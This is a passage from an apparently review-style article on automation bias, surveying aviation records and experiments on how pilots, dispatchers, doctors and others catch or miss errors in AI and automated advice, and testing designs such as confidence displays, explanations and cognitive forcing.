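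The same radar records contain a likely source of omission errors. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 flew for at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions to climb or descend. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, though some aircraft probably had technical faults. The traffic display still works in this mode, so a crew can easily fail to notice that the instructions are off and wait for one before acting.

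### Controllers and false alerts

Many of the conflict alerts that controllers receive are false, so controllers might start ignoring the true ones, as the baggage screeners did in the laboratory.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this cry-wolf effect in real traffic. They used aircraft tracks from around 495 alerts to work out which alerts were true, and whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58%. Their conference paper on the same work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false.

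Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Often the controller had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. Controllers watch the radar anyway, so they can find a conflict themselves and dismiss a false alert by looking at the aircraft involved. A baggage screener with a difficult image has much less information to judge by.

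The result was less reassuring for conflicts that were hard to picture, where controllers depended more on the system to warn them but were less likely to act when it did. Wickens and colleagues suggest changing the system to help with these conflicts, but see no need for a major overhaul. With only five facilities to compare, they could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect. Because they started from alerts, their study can't show how well controllers find conflicts that the system misses.

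An unanswered warning is therefore weak evidence that a controller made a mistake. In an earlier FAA study, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts they examined, many of which were very brief. Many of the alerts needed no action, so a low response rate alone does not show that controllers neglect warnings.

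*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Experts judged all but two of them false. Controllers there would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts, but two true alerts are far too few to measure whether they have.

### Alaska Airlines and the 32% figure

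Flyways, the route-planning software that Alaska Airlines uses, is much closer to the new AI tools than TCAS or conflict alerts are. Air Space Intelligence, which later developed SMART for the FAA, makes Flyways, and the software learns from past weather, traffic and dispatchers' decisions. While a dispatcher plans or follows a flight, it may suggest a change, such as a slightly different path with better winds that would save seven minutes. The dispatcher can accept or dismiss the suggestion.

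The airline tested Flyways for six months from mid-2020. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, Karen Kwon reported in the magazine *Aerospace America*. The airline then signed a multiyear contract. It calculated that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022, and its dispatchers were still using the software in August 2026, according to Rose.

According to the contract announcement, World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021), Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of the airline's mainline flights, and dispatchers "evaluated and accepted" 32% of the recommendations. If there was one recommendation for each of those flights, dispatchers changed the route of about one mainline flight in five. The announcement doesn't make clear whether they reviewed and rejected the other 68%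 or were too busy to look at them; a dispatcher at Alaska typically had about 20 flights to route.

When dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for a reason, such as the weather or a route that passes uncomfortably close to something. Dispatchers accepted only about a third of suggestions, so this extra step evidently didn't push them into accepting everything.

The developers also use acceptances and rejections to improve the software. They filter some of the data so that the software doesn't merely copy dispatchers' habits. But if a dispatcher accepts a poor route without noticing the problem, the software may learn that the route was good and suggest more like it.

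Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, told Kwon that Flyways needed no additional FAA oversight because it only assisted people within an existing process. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, made the more cautious claim that regulators would probably pay less attention to route planning than to AI in the aircraft's own systems, because route planning is less critical and the FAA reviews the routes. Wei's distinction is fair, but Buckendorf's argument depends on dispatchers catching the software's mistakes, and an acceptance rate can't show whether they do.

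### Turning an acceptance rate into a detection rate

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and dispatchers accept 320. They could reach that 32% acceptance rate by checking the suggestions very well, by not checking them, or by accepting wrong suggestions at a higher rate than correct ones.

| How dispatchers choose | Wrong suggestions rejected | Good suggestions rejected | Detection rate | False-override rate |
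|---|---|---|---|---|
| They spot every error | 50 of 50 | 630 of 950 | 100% | 66% |
| They choose at random | 34 of 50 | 646 of 950 | 68% | 68% |
| They are drawn to the wrong ones | 0 of 50 | 680 of 950 | 0% | 72% |

Dispatchers who reject at random would still "catch" 68% of the errors, and only their false-override rate would distinguish them from dispatchers who recognize errors. The third row is more plausible than it looks, because a route that ignores a hazard can have a larger predicted saving than one that avoids it.

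To fill in this table for a real airline, reviewers would have to judge whether each suggestion was right, including the accepted ones. Later weather and traffic data would help but can mislead, because a sensible route may run into a storm that nobody could have forecast, and a reckless one may get through safely. Reviewers would have to simulate the rejected routes, since nobody flew them. The fairest method is probably to ask experienced dispatchers to judge each suggestion from the information available at the time, without telling them what their colleague decided.

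The airline would also need a log of what the dispatcher opened before deciding. If the suggestion was wrong, a dispatcher who rejected it after reading the weather chart probably caught the error, while one who rejected it in half a second because the phone was ringing was lucky. The reasons that Flyways collects would help only with rejections, so the airline would learn more about the errors that get through if it also asked dispatchers about a random sample of acceptances.

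Measuring how often reviewers catch errors takes many reviews when errors are rare. If one suggestion in 200 is wrong, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 suggestions to encounter 100 errors, and a measured detection rate of 60% could still be off by about ten percentage points either way. An airline could get a result much faster by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans, but it would have to make sure that no planted route reached an aircraft.

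## Experiments outside aviation: people reviewing AI output

Studies of teachers, doctors and online workers who review AI output have had as many as 2,784 participants, so they can measure much smaller effects than the pilot experiments could. Many also use language models, which none of the simulator experiments with pilots did. The weakness of these studies is that few participants had anything like a pilot's regular simulator checks, a set procedure to follow, or a colleague assigned to cross-check them.

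### The same wrong mark with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct a mistake less when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI had. The mark was too harsh in one version, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where it deserved 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

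The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Error in the mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 further away (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 closer (from 0.63 closer to 0.41 further away) |

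The last column adjusts for differences between the teachers, so it doesn't exactly match the gap between the averages. For harsh marks, the AI label left teachers about 22% further from the fair mark. For lenient marks it had no clear effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The wrong mark affected teachers' grading more than the label saying who had given it. The 5 was three points from the fair mark, and teachers on average corrected only about half of that error, or less, whoever had supposedly given it. Some may have been generous on purpose when the 5 was too high, because 2 out of 10 is a discouraging mark. But generosity can't explain why they also left good work with too low a mark when the right answer was on the page.

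Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh mark because they thought a strict AI was competent. This explanation is less convincing than the main result, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and teachers generally rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

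In aviation, an overly harsh mark might correspond to an instruction from software to replace a working part, such as a pump. If people are reluctant to overrule strict software, an airline could discard many working parts before anyone objected.

### When rejecting the AI takes extra work

Designers of ranked lists have to decide whether users must explain a rejection. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar burden on 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors made by real language models.

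Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between participants. Typing therefore seems to have raised their threshold for rejecting a suggestion without making them better at distinguishing correct figures from incorrect ones. In a cockpit, where a missed error can be fatal, the harm from missing more errors could outweigh the benefit of rejecting fewer correct figures.

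About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Although the sceptics also rejected more correct figures, they were more accurate overall. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. With a tool that is rarely wrong, they could easily do worse than the enthusiasts, so this result is not a good reason for an airline to staff its operations center with people who dislike AI.

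Some participants could also earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Neither the bonus nor seeing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues think the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already trying as hard as they could.

The kind of error affected detection far more than the bonus did. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the suggestion was correct but hard to confirm without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A company that tested its diversion tool with mistyped runway lengths could therefore report a high detection rate without learning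 much about whether crews would notice missing traffic.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People who don't know enough to judge an answer can research it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right.

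The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants' final answers were right on 74%. A second group, which also received an AI-written list of things to check, scored 73%. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer.

When the AI was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after their research. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research had some value. But many of them took finding nothing against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

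It is sensible to defer to a source that is right 75% of the time if you know nothing about the subject, but it is a mistake to count that deference as a check. A dispatcher could do something similar by looking up the runway length, forecast and fire cover at airport A, finding them all fine, and becoming surer of the airport without having seen the message about the disabled aircraft. However, dispatchers know far more about airports than these freelancers knew about surgery, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when the judges are experts.

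### Doctors who saw wrong advice

Doctors are a closer match for pilots because they have years of training and remain responsible for the decision. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time, and the most experienced less than half the time.

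Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted it. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

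Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss there was about twice as large. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the results can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning cues restored some of the lost accuracy.

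Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what persuades doctors. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, the doctor saw the AI's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

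The AI raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. Whether they rejected its mistakes depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 switched (34%) |
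| AI wrong, doctor right at first | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer was reasonable, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source, compared with 66% of the rest. But a wrong answer can also come with a relevant, genuine source, which makes the error harder to reject. The numbers in the bottom row are small. Doctors who already found the AI persuasive may also have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

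A link to the original source, which one pilot in the earlier interviews wanted, could have the same effect in a cockpit. The linked page might accurately describe airport A's long runway and so seem to support the recommendation, even though, according to a separate message, half of that runway is blocked.

### Recommendations that are wrong only as a pattern

Some errors don't show in any single recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people recruited online screened job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable.

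Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference between white and non-white applicants. When the AI recommended only white applicants for high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority about 90% of the time, and they chose a non-white majority about as often when it recommended only non-white applicants. Participants followed a milder bias almost exactly. When the AI favoured white applicants for high-status jobs 74% of the time, they chose white majorities 75% of the time.

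Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. When the AI favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white applicants than they were without AI. People's stated opinion of a tool is therefore a weak guide to how much it influences them.

The 90% figure does not imply a 10% detection rate. The four applicants were similarly qualified, so accepting the two that the AI recommended was always defensible, and doing so automatically produced a majority from one group. Each participant also saw only one job with the strongest bias, which is too little to recognise a pattern.

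An airline could have the same trouble with a diversion tool that slightly favours airports where the company has a maintenance base. A captain could find nothing wrong with any one recommendation, but a review of 500 diversions might show that the tool had repeatedly failed to recommend better airports.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which measured the gender balance of their choices on a scale where higher scores are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, slightly below the 0.813 for candidates recruiters found by searching without AI. Recruiters chose most fairly when they looked through the recommendations and then searched for themselves. Unlike the participants in the résumé experiment, they could look beyond the candidates the AI had offered.

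Specialists also mostly resisted wrong advice in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). In its trial, pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 readings, or one for every ten AI errors, met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other errors, because they might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

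It is still a good result, especially since it should be hard to stay alert for errors this rare. The pathologists were judging the kind of material they had trained to interpret, whereas the freelancers had to learn a subject before they could check an answer. The online workers had the same advantage as the pathologists with the confused digits, which they could compare with the table in front of them. People seem to catch errors best when they have the evidence at hand and know how to read it, though the teachers' results show that this isn't always enough.

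### Do people and AI do better together?

A person can do better with an AI's help than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but usually beat both when the person was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall loss.

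A calculation shows how a helpful AI and a competent person can produce a disappointing team. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 63% of questions. On another 27% only the AI is right, and on 7% only the person is. If a is the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts after disagreeing at first, and s is the share of their own right answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong, the team's accuracy is:

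63% + (27% × a) + (7% × s)

The dermatology doctors accepted right advice in 64.3% of such disagreements and kept their own right answers in 64.6%. At those rates, the team would be right about 85% of the time, which is 15 points better than the person alone and 5 points worse than the AI. Even someone who never gave up a right answer would have to accept at least 74% of the AI's corrections to match the AI's accuracy. A less accurate person therefore needs to be very good at recognising when the AI is right, and their weaker knowledge makes that hard.

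In the dermatology study, the AI alone may have been more accurate than the doctors it assisted. The reported figures imply that the AI was right on about 87% of the 192 questions that three doctors rated, while 82.6% of all the assisted doctors' answers were right. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

Newer medical evidence is broadly similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which doctors with language models outperformed doctors without them on several diagnostic measures. The benefit varied widely, and the researchers saw a substantial risk that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but were not clearly better than the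 AI alone.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, while information that the AI lacked did. One reason is that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions and their own information as independent evidence. A captain would make the second mistake by reading old airport data, then becoming more confident because the software's ranking, based on the same data, matched their own conclusion.

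A person working with an AI may outscore both the AI and people working alone without catching the AI's errors. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot did outscore both. Recchia and colleagues later found in the transcripts that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. That strategy can raise the score even if nobody detects a mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. It no longer helps once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

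### What transfers to cockpits and operations centers

The error rates in these experiments don't transfer, partly because the AI was wrong so often in most of them.

| Study | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | 4 times in 7 | The original table and the counting rules |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Doctors | 1 time in 2, in the group with errors | The written case and medical references |
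| Recchia and colleagues | Freelancers | 1 time in 4 | Anything online except other AI tools |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology doctors | About 1 time in 8 | The sources the AI cited |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | About 1 time in 44 | The pathology material itself |

None of these results shows how carefully people check a tool after months without a visible failure. Most of the participants also had only one task, so even the doctors' results could be too optimistic for a busy cockpit.

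Aviation also has advantages that most of these reviewers lacked, such as a first officer to question a bad choice and the higher stakes of a real flight. The doctors' 20-hour course was much shorter than a pilot's training and had no simulator, but it is still a reason for caution about classroom training on AI.

The findings should apply best to ground staff who read text at a desk and handle many separate cases. A mechanic who asks a language model about a fault is in nearly the same position as the dermatology doctors, with a fluent answer, a link to a manual and time to read it. The mechanic may confirm that the manual describes how to replace the pump without checking whether the pump caused the fault. Dispatchers who must type a reason for each rejection resemble the online workers who had to enter a correct figure, but dispatchers know the subject and may later have to explain the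 delay.

The closest parallel in the cockpit is probably how pilots search for evidence. The simulator pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover, like the freelancers, could check the facts they had and find no evidence against the first suggestion.

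## Tests of designs and training meant to improve checking

Designers have tried to improve checking by changing what the screen shows or when. Airlines and airports can also train people differently, add a second checker or plant errors on purpose. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on pilots, but most on students or online workers.

### Showing the situation instead of a command

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, but the two stalls need nearly opposite recoveries. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays to help pilots with ice. A status display showed information about the icing, and a command display showed what to do about it. Nine pilots used each display, and another nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The researchers varied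 the displays' accuracy, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the aid was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions, where pilots presumably had less experience to check the aid against. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that a status display may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

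With a status display, the pilot still has to work out the response, and so has a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is flying. The result also agrees with the military experiment in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. But with nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, and even with the status display, pilots did worse when it was wrong than they did with no display. In the invented diversion, a tablet that listed the airports without ranking them would still show the whole runway as open.

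Pilots also need time to work out a response. TCAS gives commands because pilots have only seconds to avoid a collision, whereas a captain choosing an airport has a few minutes. Continuous support, which Zhang and colleagues tested on pilots, lets them do some of this work during the quiet part of the flight.

### Showing how sure the software is

If a pilot knows only that an aid is right 90% of the time, all its advice looks equally reliable. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually updated the icing aid's confidence in its own advice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half saw the updated confidence, and the other half knew only the aid's overall reliability.

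Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it turned out to be wrong. The second result matters because most experiments on wrong advice end when the person accepts it, while a real crew can often reverse the decision later. For example, a captain who has turned towards one airport can still turn away if the tablet's confidence drops ten minutes later.

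A confidence display helps only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% confident is right about 90% of the time. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If 20 of the errors are among those 100, a dispatcher who checks only the doubtful ones will review two-thirds of the errors by checking a tenth of the recommendations. But if the errors come from old data, and the confidence calculation doesn't include the data's age, the marks will be unrelated to the errors. The 100 doubtful recommendations will then contain about three of the 30 errors, and the display will give the dispatcher a reason to skip the other 27.

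*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* reports mixed results outside aviation. It cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence percentages had little effect on people who also knew the model's overall accuracy. The icing display may have worked better because the confidence it showed kept changing while the pilots could still act on it.

### When explanations help

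People can use an explanation to test a recommendation, but they often just take it as a sign that the software is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think* that judging every explanation is hard work, so people instead form a general opinion of the AI and use it to decide whether to follow the AI's recommendations.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, it isn't worth checking, so explanations that are easier to check should reduce overreliance. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze.

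A simulated AI picked the right exit from a maze 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide and very tedious to solve by hand. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

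An explanation is most likely to help when the task is hard and the explanation makes errors easy to see. Rebuilding an airline's schedule is a good candidate because no controller can check the whole plan, but a controller can check a line like "this crew exceeds its duty limit by 20 minutes" in seconds.

The mazes were also a favourable test, because the whole maze was on the screen and the explanation always exposed the error. An explanation of why airport A has the best runway, based on 40-minute-old data, would leave out anything that had changed since. To expose this error, the software would have to compare its data with newer messages and show that one about this runway had not been used in the ranking. A designer who could build that would probably also use the message to correct the ranking, but the warning would still be useful when the software couldn't interpret the message.

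### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. In one version, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they chose before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

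| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite wrong advice. But people who never saw the advice did much better on the same questions, so forcing recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three versions didn't differ significantly, and showing the AI's confidence along with its explanation made no significant difference either.

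Overall accuracy barely changed. A rough calculation from the averages in the table suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. The gap could be chance. If it is real, forcing would do more harm than good with a tool that is wrong only 2% of the time, unless missing an error is much worse than overriding correct advice.

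Participants also gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They found forcing more complex than the ordinary designs, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. On the full task, which also included choosing a replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. Pilots may enjoy such work more than most people do, but airlines also have to design for tired crews.

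A 30-second wait for each suggestion adds up to half an hour for a dispatcher who receives 60 in a shift. Zhang and colleagues raise another objection, that people get no help from the AI while making their own decision. In the invented diversion, the captain would have to gather the weather and runway data by hand, work the tablet was supposed to save. The tablet could avoid this by showing the data immediately and delaying only the ranking.

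It is also unclear how much the order matters for professionals, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved with either order.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. For airport A, the tablet might list the long runway and the maintenance base as points in favour, and the age of the runway data as a point against. It would do the same for B and C, without recommending one of the three.

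*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an early experiment with encouraging results. In it, 302 lay people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. An AI model gave the wrong price range for half of the houses. One group saw the model's answer with an explanation, another saw only the explanation, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
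|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 74% | 18% |
| Explanation only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every option | 53% | 24% |

Showing evidence on every option reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about seven, without taking significantly longer. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the evidence does more good than harm only when the model is wrong at least 24% of the time. If only one false override in five ends badly, as in the earlier calculations, the threshold falls to 6%. Both thresholds are optimistic because they assume that everyone who avoids a wrong answer finds the right one.

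In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house strongly suggested a medium price, and everybody chose medium, although the price was high. Removing the recommendation doesn't help much when the evidence makes the wrong option look best.

Later experiments were less favourable. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence on both sides had the worst average score of the five groups, though the differences were not significant. They took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation.

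Only 63% of people in the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time. When they described their reasoning afterwards, they mentioned 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. They seem to have left part of the thinking to the software even though it hadn't recommended anything.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) again tested letting people explore the evidence without a recommendation. The 290 participants had to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and the AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence this way were no more accurate than the others, and took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given a plain recommendation.

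Benk and Miller found that people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those with no AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations reduced the evidence they needed just as much.

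An engine inspector whose standard shifted in this way would reject more sound blades and miss fewer damaged ones. A company that measured only accuracy might not notice the change. The shift could still be an improvement where misses do more harm than false alarms, because the participants without AI were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present.

None of these participants worked in aviation, and most had little knowledge of their own to add. Experts might benefit more from the evidence, but they may also refuse the extra work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study in a clinical setting, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

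### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Aviation usually deals with human error by having a second person check. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared this with two cheaper remedies in an experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest in pairs on a simplified flying task, which involved keeping a marker on a moving target, watching gauges and responding to points on a map. An automated aid announced most events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

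In each pair, the student acting as pilot pressed all the buttons. The copilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor telling students during training that they must verify each one made a difference.

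Teaching students about omission and commission errors worked better. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The training may have helped more than telling them again to be careful because it explained what kind of mistake people make and why. The students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so the result is compatible with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

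In another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students and a similar task, people without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events, compared with 2.44 for people who had it. No combination of partner, reminder and training brought the average close to 0.18. However, removing the aid would also have had a drawback, because people who had it responded correctly to more events overall.

The copilots may have contributed little because they had their own work to do, or because each student expected the other to watch, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone.

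A real first officer may well catch more errors than these student copilots did, because airline crews train together and have set procedures for cross-checking. Skitka mentions a related simulation in which automation bias remained a problem for professional pilots in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. Copilots may also find it hard to correct a captain, who outranks them. *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making* examined serious airline events from 2000 to 2020 and found that in most of them the captain was flying and the copilot was monitoring. That pattern is consistent with an effect of rank, but records of serious events leave out the flights on which copilots did correct the captain.

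Two people who read the same screen tend to miss the same errors, so a second person would probably catch more by using different information or by choosing an airport before hearing the first person's choice. In the invented diversion, the dispatcher could check the latest messages about the three airports without opening the ranked list. This would be easy to try in a simulator.

### Experiencing failures in training

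Another way to make people check an aid's advice is to let the aid fail during training. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people controlled a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before acting on a diagnosis. People who had experienced failures during training checked significantly more. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked the least.

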